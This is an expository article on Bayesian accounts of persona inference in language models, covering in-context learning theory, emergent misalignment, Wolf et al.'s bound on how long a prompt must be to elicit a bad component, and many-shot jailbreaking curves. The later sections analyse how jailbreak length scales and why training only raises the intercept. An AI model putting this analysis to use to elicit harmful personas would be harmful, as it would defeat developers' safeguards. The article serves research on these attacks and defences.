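# Bayesian models of persona inference in language models

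## Characters as hidden variables and Bayes' rule

Bayesian models of persona inference are mathematical accounts of how one language model comes to write like many different people. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it produces text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Many researchers explain its behaviour by saying that it infers which character is speaking and continues as that character would. Bayesian models treat each character as a hypothesis and the text as evidence for or against it, so that the language model's behaviour depends on how probable each character has become.

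### Text by many authors

Developers first train the network only to predict the next token. They feed it books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next in the text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

Pretraining text often contradicts itself because the people who wrote it disagree, but a single document is mostly consistent. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a good predictor therefore has to guess who wrote the text. For example, if a document assumes that rutabagas are sentient, the likely opinions of someone who believes this are a much better guide to the next sentence than the average opinion about rutabagas.

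Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors write only propositions from a set A, a third write only propositions from a set B, and a third accept everything in both sets, including contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. The trained network's own articles looked like the work of individual authors. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author, and the other 36% only with an author who accepts everything. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. The internal state also affected the output. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state of A-articles, it produced A-propositions 89% of the time.

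An accuracy of 98% is close to the best possible if A and B are equally large, they share no propositions, and each proposition takes up one token. Andreas's description leaves these assumptions open. Under them, an A-author always opens with five A-propositions, and an author who accepts everything does so one time in 32. The best possible guesser is wrong only when an accept-everything author draws all five propositions from one side, which happens in one article in 48, so its accuracy is 97.9%. On these assumptions, the network's internal state held about as much information about the author as the text did.

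The author type here is a simple case of a *persona*: a character or type of author that a language model can imitate, treated as a hidden variable that explains its text. A hidden variable affects the data but never appears in it. Researchers define personas differently. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) puts personas one level above authors, so that the BBC is one "agent" and truthful agents as a group share a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word for the traits, values and style that persist across a single speaker's documents. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), a persona is any consistent pattern of behaviour that a brief description can capture, such as "sycophantic". A contributor to the forum discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?* would also count "wikipedia article", since knowing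 the kind of document makes the next token easier to predict. Another participant liked that definition but doubted that the variables behind a document's text are automatically the ones that shape a model's goals and values. The choice of definition affects the mathematics because a Bayesian calculation starts from a list of hypotheses, and each definition gives a different list.

One of the two main ways to move a model from one persona to another is to change the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, while the weights stay fixed. When the prompt contains worked examples (each one a "shot") and the model's behaviour shifts to match them, researchers call this in-context learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how one team prompted a model with fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully, and the model continued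 the next conversation in the same way.

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller dataset, that changes the model's weights. In post-training, developers fine-tune a base model extensively, using example dialogues, human preferences or rewards, to turn it into a dependable assistant. Marks and his co-authors, who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue that post-training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, from material that pretraining supplied.

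### What the informal claim leaves out

The claim that a language model infers who is speaking and continues accordingly is easy to accept and hard to refute. One example is its explanation of emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it went on to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would insert security holes into someone's code unprompted, and the answer is quite possibly a malicious one.

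In a LessWrong comment on *The Persona Selection Model*, a reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are badly taught and mean no harm, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code could also have been taken as confirmation. The reader asked for surprising predictions made in advance. Marks replied that the code in question looks far more blatant than ordinary carelessness, and that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. Malicious behaviour should then be more common than it was, even if it stays rare.

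Neither of them said how probable such code would be from a malicious author and how probable from a careless one. To turn the claim into a model that could settle such a dispute, somebody has to write down four things:

1. A list of hypotheses, such as "malicious coder", "careless coder" and "sarcastic coder".
2. A prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence arrives.
3. Likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis.
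4. A rule that leads from the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence, to what the model does next.

### Bayes' rule on the log-odds scale

Bayes' rule connects the first three items. Let $c$ be a persona, $c'$ the alternative (every other way of behaving, lumped together) and $x$ the text so far. The definition of conditional probability gives

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(c'\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c')\,p(c')}{p(x)}.$$

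Dividing one equation by the other removes $p(x)$, which is the hard part to compute. What remains is a statement about odds, that is, about the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}\times\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}}_{\text{posterior log-odds}}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}}_{\text{prior log-odds}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}}_{\text{log-likelihood ratio}}.$$

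If $x$ consists of $n$ examples that are independent once the persona is fixed, the last term is a sum with one entry per example. The sigmoid function $\sigma(L)=1/(1+e^{-L})$ converts log-odds $L$ back to a probability. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use this two-way split between a persona and its complement in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

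The equation also resolves the disagreement over insecure code, because the reader was talking about the prior log-odds and Marks about the log-likelihood ratio. Suppose one coder in a thousand is malicious, and a malicious coder is ten times as likely as the others to write a given piece of code. Reading that code raises the probability that its author is malicious from 0.1% to about 1%. The author is still very probably harmless, as the reader said, but is about ten times as likely to be malicious as before, as Marks said.

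A thousand such pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.02, would multiply the odds of malice by about 400 million if they were independent. Malice would then be nearly certain, but Marks describes broadly malicious behaviour in these fine-tuned models as quite rare. Perhaps the examples are far from independent, or they mostly support the hypothesis "careless coder" instead. A Bayesian model has to specify how evidence accumulates over many examples before anyone can check it.

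### Ten examples

Suppose a persona has prior odds of 1 to 999, and each example in the prompt is twice as likely under the persona as under the alternative. Each example then doubles the odds. In natural logarithms, the log odds start at −6.91 and rise by 0.69 with each example, so the odds are even after 6.91 / 0.69, or almost exactly ten examples.

The posterior also predicts how likely the model is to give a particular answer. If the persona gives some typical answer with probability 0.9 and the alternative gives it with probability 0.45, the model's probability of giving that answer is the average of 0.9 and 0.45, weighted by the current probabilities of the two hypotheses.

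| Examples | Odds | Log-odds | Probability of the persona | Chance of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | −6.91 | 0.1% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 32 : 999 | −3.44 | 3.1% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 999 | 0.02 | 50.6% | 67.8% |
| 15 | 32,768 : 999 | 3.49 | 97.0% | 88.7% |

The first five examples raise the probability of the persona by three percentage points, and the next five raise it by more than 47. After fifteen, further examples raise it little. Every example carries the same weight, so the log-odds rise in a straight line, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve. No sudden event inside the model is needed to explain the steep part of the curve. An observer who watched only the answers might still look for one, because the examples would seem to have little effect for a while and then the answers would change abruptly.

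A rare persona is easier to elicit than its low prior suggests. If each example doubles the persona's odds, cutting the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million only raises the break-even point from about ten examples to twenty. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write the model's output distribution as $\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$, where $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component with prior weight $\alpha$ and $P_+$ is a well-behaved one. If each new sentence drawn from $P_-$ favours that component by at least a fixed amount of evidence on average, then for any $\alpha$ above zero some prompt makes the model behave like $P_-$. Post-training that shrinks $\alpha$ without reaching zero makes that prompt longer. Whether a real model satisfies these assumptions has to be measured.

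### Mixtures, and what they do not prove

The last column of the table comes from a mixture model, one whose predictions are the average of several component predictors, weighted by their current probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\;p(c\mid x).$$

This is the usual form of the fourth ingredient, the rule that links the posterior to behaviour. *PICLe* (2024) uses the same sum in a method for eliciting a chosen persona from a model. The method fills the prompt with the examples that have the highest likelihood ratio in that persona's favour.

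The formula is less of a discovery than it may seem. A language model's next-token probabilities, multiplied together, give a probability $P$ for every whole text. Anyone may write $P$ as a weighted sum of components, $P=\sum_i w_iP_i$, and the probability of $y$ after the prompt $x$ is then

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(x)\,P_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(x)}.$$

The weight on component $i$ has changed from $w_i$ to its posterior, $w_iP_i(x)/\sum_j w_jP_j(x)$. This follows from conditional probability, without a separate inference step. But the same algebra works for any decomposition, including one that separates texts with an even number of letters from those with an odd number. So the fact that a prompt "reweights the components" is not evidence that a model contains characters. The claim has substance only if the components are few, people can recognise them as characters, and researchers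 can measure their likelihoods separately.

Even the algebra does not carry over to fine-tuning, which changes the network's weights. Nothing guarantees that this only changes the probabilities of existing components rather than adding new ones.

### Three separate questions

If each of $n$ examples has the same likelihood ratio, the posterior log-odds equal a starting value plus a constant times $n$, so the posterior probability follows an S-shaped curve. Logistic regression fits the same curve with the same two free parameters, an intercept and a slope, without assuming anything about characters. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the Bayesian account. It is more informative when the two parameters are not fitted to the curve itself, for instance when a researcher measures the likelihood ratio on single examples and then computes the whole curve without further adjustment.

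A stricter test is whether the formula can predict behaviour that was not used to fit it, and do so better than other curves, including ones without priors. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* defines a persona's elicitation rate as the fraction of a model's sampled responses that show the persona, and compares the rate on the kind of prompt used in fine-tuning with the rate on other kinds. Across many models and training set-ups, the two rates often fall on a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A researcher can forecast from that line without a theory of what the model infers, so a Bayesian account has to forecast better than the line to justify its extra terms.

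Researchers can also test whether anything inside the network corresponds to the terms of the formula. In Andreas's encyclopedia, the experimenter created the authors and so knows the correct posterior for every article. For models trained on real text, the correct posterior isn't known. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) attempts the test on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It prompts each model with a growing list of statements that one persona would make and measures how far the model's internal state points towards each of three personas. By the end of the list, the coefficient on the right persona averages 0.96, where 1 would mean that the state lies wholly at that persona. A posterior should also move towards the right persona as statements accumulate. But a pretrained model has no known prior over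 personas, as the paper acknowledges, so there is no exact posterior to compare with the 0.96.

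## In-context learning as inference about a hidden source

Comparing a network with the correct posterior requires training text with a known prior, and the simplest way to get such text is to invent it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) did this for tasks instead of characters in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, to explain in-context learning in models trained only to predict text. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" followed by "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 assigns its highest probability to "Polish", although OpenAI did not train it specifically to learn from examples. They propose that the examples reveal what kind of document the text belongs to, and the model continues that kind of document.

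### One hidden concept per document

A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In a hidden Markov model, each state emits a token, and an observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the states from them. A biography, for instance, might move from a "name" state to a "nationality" state to an "occupation" state, emitting "Albert Einstein", "German" and "physicist".

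Xie and colleagues generate each pretraining document in two steps. They draw a concept $\theta$ from a prior $p(\theta)$, which fixes the table of transition probabilities between states, and then run the hidden Markov model with that table until the document ends. The concept never changes within a document, so the early sentences carry information about the later ones. The pretraining distribution is therefore a mixture with one component per concept. They assume that the language model has learned this distribution exactly, in which case its prediction after any prompt is

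$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta .$$

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It is the mixture formula for personas, with concepts in place of personas. If the posterior $p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$ concentrates on one concept as examples accumulate, the model appears to have learned the task.

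### A prompt unlike any training document

A prompt in this set-up consists of $n$ examples, each followed by a delimiter such as a line break, and then a final question. Xie and colleagues generate every example with a fresh run of the hidden Markov model under the same concept $\theta^*$. Each example is $k$ tokens long, and its last token is the answer.

No biography in the training data jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt as a whole is very improbable under every concept. This is an obstacle because the textbook theorem on how posteriors concentrate typically assumes that observations are independent or drawn from the model itself, and the joined examples are neither.

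The way round it is that Bayes' rule only uses ratios. Write $S_n$ for the $n$ examples and $x$ for the final question, and define the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

$$r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}.$$

The posterior odds of $\theta$ against $\theta^*$ are then the prior odds times $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$. An improbable join between examples cancels out of the ratio if it is equally improbable under both concepts. If its probabilities differ, it leaves an error, which the theorem's assumptions keep below a fixed amount per example. Within each example, $\theta^*$ generates the tokens in the ordinary way, so they are evidence for it.

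The theorem needs the evidence to exceed the error for every rival concept $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence, in log-odds, that the $j$-th token of an example gives against $\theta$. The two error terms bound the error from the unusual way each example begins and from the delimiter. When this distinguishability condition holds, $r_n(\theta)$ tends to a negative number for every rival, so $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$ shrinks to zero. As $n$ goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under $\theta^*$, and no predictor has a lower error rate.

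Suppose each example supplies 0.5 nats of evidence for the right concept and the joins between examples can remove at most 0.3. The net gain is at least 0.2 nats per example, so fifty examples multiply the odds by at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the joins could remove 0.6, the theorem would not guarantee any gain.

It rests on several further assumptions:

1. The model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly.
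2. The prompt's concept $\theta^*$ is one of the concepts in the prior.
3. Only special delimiter states emit the delimiter, they always do so, and no concept makes the delimiter much more likely than another does.
4. Examples in the prompt begin roughly as text begins after a delimiter in training. The tolerated gap is a quarter of the margin between the best answer and the runner-up.
5. Every transition has positive probability under $\theta^*$, so the prompt is never impossible.

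The conclusion covers only which answer ranks highest in the limit of many examples. It does not determine how much probability the model gives that answer, or how its predictions change as examples are added.

Some concepts may be too similar to $\theta^*$ to meet the condition. Xie and colleagues show that such concepts also give similar answers, and that under further assumptions the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. Longer examples should therefore help even when the additional tokens are irrelevant to the answer, because those tokens still provide evidence about the concept.

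### What small networks learned from invented text

To see whether networks trained in the ordinary way behave like this, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. It has five concepts with equal priors. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities (a stand-in for "Einstein") with one of ten properties (a stand-in for "nationality"), and the concept determines which properties tend to follow which. At each step, the entity stays the same with probability at least 0.9. The training set has 1,000 documents and about ten million tokens. They trained transformers and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, then prompted each network with up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens each, using 2,500 prompts for each combination of example count and length.

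Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of ten tokens, the averages over five training runs were as follows:

| Network | Parameters | Validation loss (vocabulary of 50) | Accuracy (vocabulary of 50) | Accuracy (vocabulary of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 1.50 | 60.2% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 1.33 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
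| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 1.33 | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28M | 1.35 | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token then gives away more about the hidden state behind it.

In control experiments, Xie and colleagues found that examples in the prompt did not help a transformer trained on documents from a single concept. Training on random transitions, which cover every possible pair of tokens, did not produce in-context learning either. The network needed documents that were each internally consistent but differed from one another. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. Bayes' rule implies this, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. For personas, this would mean that a prompt can select only characters already learned in pretraining. However,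 Xie and colleagues suggest that a network that learned content and form separately might handle new combinations of the two.

Other results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, but order does not affect the joint likelihood of independent examples. In GINC the hidden state carries over a little from one example to the next, so the exact posterior would also depend on order, but Xie and colleagues measured the networks' accuracy and not how far they were from that posterior. They also stress that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one at the same validation loss, which a theory containing only the training distribution cannot explain. The evidence for this difference is thin, because with the vocabulary of 50, the 95% intervals are ±7.1 points for the 12-layer network and ±3.4 for the 16-layer one, wider than the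 gap between their accuracies.

They also ran one check on GPT-3, using a passage-completion test called LAMBADA. Five short examples gave an accuracy of 69.8% on short test passages, and five examples about twice as long gave 70.7%. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The theory predicts this ordering, but the differences are under two percentage points.

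### Why minimizing log-loss leads to a posterior

Xie and colleagues assumed that the network matches its training distribution. We can expect something close to this because of a short argument about log-loss, the negative log-likelihood of each token as it arrives, which pretraining minimizes. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives the argument, following *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

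Let $\xi$ be the distribution that produces the training sequences and $\rho$ any predictor. The expected log-loss of $\rho$ exceeds that of $\xi$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\;\ge\;0,$$

and the excess is zero only if $\rho=\xi$. So the best predictor is the training distribution itself. Now suppose that each sequence comes from a task $\tau$ drawn with probability $\psi(\tau)$. Then $\xi(x)=\sum_\tau\psi(\tau)\,\tau(x)$ is a mixture with one component per task, so its next-token prediction is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior probability of each task given the text so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because a network that predicts as well as possible will give the same outputs as someone applying it.

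The argument describes the optimal predictor, which a trained network may not match. Genewein and colleagues note that a network can match it only if some setting of its weights represents that predictor and training finds that setting. They tested both conditions on strings of zeros and ones in which the frequency of ones changes at unmarked points, a simple analogue of a document that changes topic. Exact Bayesian algorithms exist for some versions of this problem. On 10,000 strings of 256 symbols, an LSTM trained on such data predicted as well as the optimal algorithm, with neither given the locations of the changes.

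### Where the result is exact, and web text

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use the term Bayes-filtered transformer for a transformer trained by log-loss on sequences generated by drawing a hidden task from a prior and then generating the sequence from that task. The name refers to the training targets, because at every position the true distribution of the next token given the preceding ones is already the output of Bayes' rule. According to Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, the transformer equals the posterior-weighted mixture exactly under infinite data, infinite capacity and perfect optimization. Any transformer trained in practice only approximates that mixture.

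In simple cases the approximation is good. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of coin flips, drawing a new coin for each sequence from a uniform prior over biases. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the correct probability of another one is 6/34, or 17.6%. Many different posteriors have the same mean, so the network's prediction for the next flip cannot identify its posterior. The researchers therefore had the network continue the sequence many times and recorded the share of ones in each long continuation. If the network behaves like a Bayesian, each share is a draw from its posterior over the coin's bias. The histogram of these shares closely matched the correct posterior, and the same procedure with an empty prompt recovered the uniform prior.

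A trained network's prior can also differ from the one in its training data. When researchers draw a fixed set of tasks from a wider range and train only on those, the optimal predictor puts all its prior on that set. But if the set is large enough, trained transformers behave as if their prior covered the whole range. With sets of intermediate size, they first generalize to the whole range and later specialize to the training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues reproduced both effects.

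Web text is much further from the ideal, although the log-loss argument still applies. The best predictor of web text is also a mixture, but its components need not be characters. The process that generates a GINC document includes choosing a concept, but web text was not produced by first drawing a character from a list, and the prior and likelihoods are unknown. Many documents, such as forum threads and news articles full of quotations, have several sources. Andreas points out that training corpora also contain text from automated processes and text written with no particular communicative purpose.

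A further gap concerns prompts. The excess log-loss is an average over beginnings of text that the training distribution actually produces:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\xi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\xi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

A network can therefore be close to the optimum on average and still be far from it after a prompt that almost never occurs in training, because an error there adds almost nothing to the average loss. Prompts made of joined examples are this rare, and so are many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an exact fit everywhere. Chatbots are a further complication because post-training with rewards does not minimize log-loss on documents.

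### From tasks to characters

To get from concepts to characters, replace the rule for ordering properties with a description of an author. Andreas does this with a standard model of agents from philosophy, in which a person has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ on the basis of them, and then acts. He writes the production of a text $U$ as three draws:

$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot\mid I).$$

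A training corpus contains only the $U$s, and Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of their distribution. The hidden variable is now a combination of beliefs and aims, which is much richer than a choice among five transition tables.

Another difference is that the three draws pick the author before the first word, whereas a language model starts generating text with no author. Each token it samples then adds evidence about who the author is. If the model writes that rutabagas are sentient, that claim makes it more likely to continue as someone who believes it.

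Andreas's evidence from real text covers only parts of this picture. In one study he reviews, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit by hand controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. He also reviews results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most frequent answer online is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the examples in these prompts concerned the test questions, so they could not have supplied the facts. But the professor's prompt also stated that he wanted to answer truthfully, so the gain may come partly from following a description.

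The conditions in Xie and colleagues' theorem carry over to characters, but distinguishability becomes harder to satisfy. A sincere helper and a con artist who is still winning someone's trust may write the same sentences, and a prompt made of those sentences does not change the odds between them. This matters only once the conversation reaches a point where the two would respond differently.

### How a rare component takes over

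Wolf and colleagues apply this reasoning to bad behaviour with a two-component model, $P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$. They assume a function that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, and they require the average score of $P_-$ to stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. They also require each new sentence from $P_-$ to add, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence $\beta$, in log-odds, for $P_-$ over $P_+$, however long the text already is.

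The bound then follows in a few steps. On average, a text $s$ of $|s|$ sentences from $P_-$ has a log-likelihood ratio above $\beta|s|$, so at least one such text reaches that value. Used as a prompt, it leaves $P_+$ with a posterior weight of at most $\frac1\alpha e^{-\beta|s|}$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon/4$ and solving for the length gives

$$|s|=\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right).$$

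Scores differ by at most 2, so a weight of $\epsilon/4$ on the good component raises the average score by at most $\epsilon/2$. The model's next sentence therefore scores below $\gamma+\epsilon$ on average.

The bound on prompt length depends on the prior weight $\alpha$ only through its logarithm. With $\epsilon=0.1$, $\beta=5$ and $\log\frac1\alpha=18$, which puts $\alpha$ at about 15 in a billion, the bound is 4.3 sentences. If post-training made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the bound would rise to 5.7. A larger $\beta$ lowers the bound, so training that makes a behaviour rarer but more distinctive could make it easier to elicit.

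Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common defences. A fixed prompt that asks for good behaviour lengthens the required attack in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user has to write more in total. Sampling $N$ replies and keeping the best one adds only $\log N/\beta$ sentences to the attack.

They used Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta that had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback (post-training with rewards based on people's preferences). No method exists for extracting the true components from a model, so they used the unmodified chat model as a stand-in for $P_+$ and, for $P_-$, a copy fine-tuned on statements showing the opposite of a behaviour such as agreeableness. They estimated $\beta$ at about 20. When they prompted the chat model with text from the ill-behaved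 copy, its predictions approached the copy's. A straight-line fit to the first few sentences predicted a switch after about three sentences, close to what they observed, and an initial prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the switch by about one sentence. In the base model, $\beta$ was about five times smaller. They conjecture that post-training may lower $\alpha$ and raise $\beta$ together.

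None of this establishes that a real model has such components. Wolf and colleagues used the chat model as $P_+$ when they estimated $\beta$ and as the whole mixture when they measured convergence. One model cannot be both, so the fitted values are rough descriptions of the stand-ins. Requiring $P_-$ to stay distinguishable at every length is also a strong assumption, and if the gap narrows as the text grows, the logarithmic dependence on $\alpha$ can fail. The bound concerns the next sentence and gives a sufficient length, so shorter attacks may exist. It covers only models with frozen weights, and it treats the behaviour scores as given, although people often disagree about what counts as bad behaviour.

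### Many personas at once

*PICLe* replaces the two components with a family of personas $\phi$, each with its own weight $\alpha_\phi$, and combines this with Xie and colleagues' integral over concepts. The paper mistakenly matches $\alpha_\phi$ to $p(\phi\mid x)$, the posterior after the prompt, whereas $\alpha$ in the two-component model is the weight before any prompt.

To estimate a candidate example's likelihood ratio, the method fine-tunes a copy of the model on statements typical of the target persona. It then subtracts the example's log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the copy, and puts the three highest-scoring examples in the prompt. The test asks the model whether it would make each of 300 held-out statements, yes or no, for each of 99 personas. Llama 2 7B chat gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time without examples, 79.7% with three random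 ones, 84.6% with the three most similar to the test statement, and 88.1% with the three with the highest ratios. Selecting examples by the ratio also gave the highest accuracy for Vicuna (78.6%) and GPT-J (67.0%).

Most of the improvement on Llama 2 came from having examples at all. The ratio scored 3.5 points higher than the similarity rule, but a model with no internal mixture might also respond well to statements that are typical of a persona and unusual otherwise.

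## The power law in many-example prompts

Xie and colleagues proved which answer a model comes to favour as examples accumulate, but not how quickly. Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured the speed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), using prompts with up to a few hundred examples of an assistant behaving in ways its developers had trained it to avoid. In Bayesian terms, the examples are evidence for a persona with a low prior, and the curve of the model's behaviour against the number of examples shows how that evidence adds up.

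### The measured curves

Anil and colleagues recorded the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of one specified undesirable answer:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(a^*\mid n\text{ examples},\,q^*)\big].$$

Here $q^*$ is a final question and $a^*$ is its specified answer. The average is over many final questions and random selections of examples. An NLL of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of one half, and an NLL of zero corresponds to a probability of one.

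The NLL changes long before the difference is noticeable in the model's replies. In each of four categories in one set of requests, Claude 2.0, a 2023 chat model from Anthropic, gave an undesirable reply at most three times in 256 after eight examples. After 205 examples, it did so 39% to 73% of the time, depending on the category.

In the main comparison, Anil and colleagues tested five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) on yes/no questions about psychopathic traits. They also tested Claude 2.0 on other malign traits, on harmful requests, and on harmless questions paired with insulting answers in the examples. For a comparison unrelated to harm, they ran the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six ordinary question-answering datasets, such as TriviaQA.

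In all these settings the NLL followed roughly the same form once the prompt held enough examples:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K.$$

If $K$ is zero, this is a power law, which plots as a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ when both axes are logarithmic. Each time the number of shots grows by a given factor, the NLL shrinks by a constant factor. With $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, quadrupling the shots halves the NLL. If $K$ is positive, the NLL cannot fall below $K$, and the line flattens as the NLL approaches it.

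The formula breaks down at zero shots, where it gives an infinite NLL. A bounded variant avoids this:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n)=C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The curve starts at $C+K$, stays nearly level while $n$ is well below $n_c$, and then becomes the ordinary power law. Anil and colleagues found that it fit the psychopathy results of four models from an older family well, even with few shots, though they conceded that the extra parameter might explain the good fit.

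The fitted lines differ greatly in steepness. When the specified answer is a written reply to a harmful request, its NLL stays between roughly 400 and 560 nats from one shot to 64, so the average slope cannot be much steeper than 0.1. On the yes/no questions about malign traits, the plotted values range from about 10 nats down to about 0.001.

Much of this contrast may come from $K$. A long reply has many possible wordings, and no number of examples will tell the model which one the researchers wrote down. The slope on the log-log plot is

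$$-\alpha\;\frac{C n^{-\alpha}}{C n^{-\alpha}+K},$$

so a large floor hides a fast decline. If 100 of 120 nats are floor and $\alpha$ is 1, the plot shows a slope of only 0.17. Slopes from datasets with short and long answers are therefore not comparable unless $K$ is known.

Two features of the measurements limit how strongly the straight lines support a power law. Anil and colleagues reported no error bars, saying they were describing trends. They also measured the NLL at many shot counts within the same long prompts, so neighbouring points share most of their data and the curves look smoother than they would with independent samples.

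Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks, so they learned faster from the examples. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, a law with a single exponent fitted models of all sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Model size changed only a separate term that replaced $K$. That law did not fit the psychopathy questions.

### Did training move the intercept or the slope?

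On a log-log plot, $C$ sets the height of the line, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. They measured both during ordinary post-training, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. The line moved up, so the undesirable answer became less likely at any given number of shots, but the line did not get flatter.

They then fine-tuned a model on prompts with up to ten bad examples followed by a good final reply, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result, and none of the training changed $K$ significantly.

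With $K=0$, the number of shots needed to reach a given NLL is $(C/\mathrm{NLL})^{1/\alpha}$. Doubling $C$ raises the intercept without changing the slope, and it multiplies the required shots by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 1,024 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Raising the intercept can prevent a short prompt from eliciting the behaviour, but a long enough prompt still elicits it.

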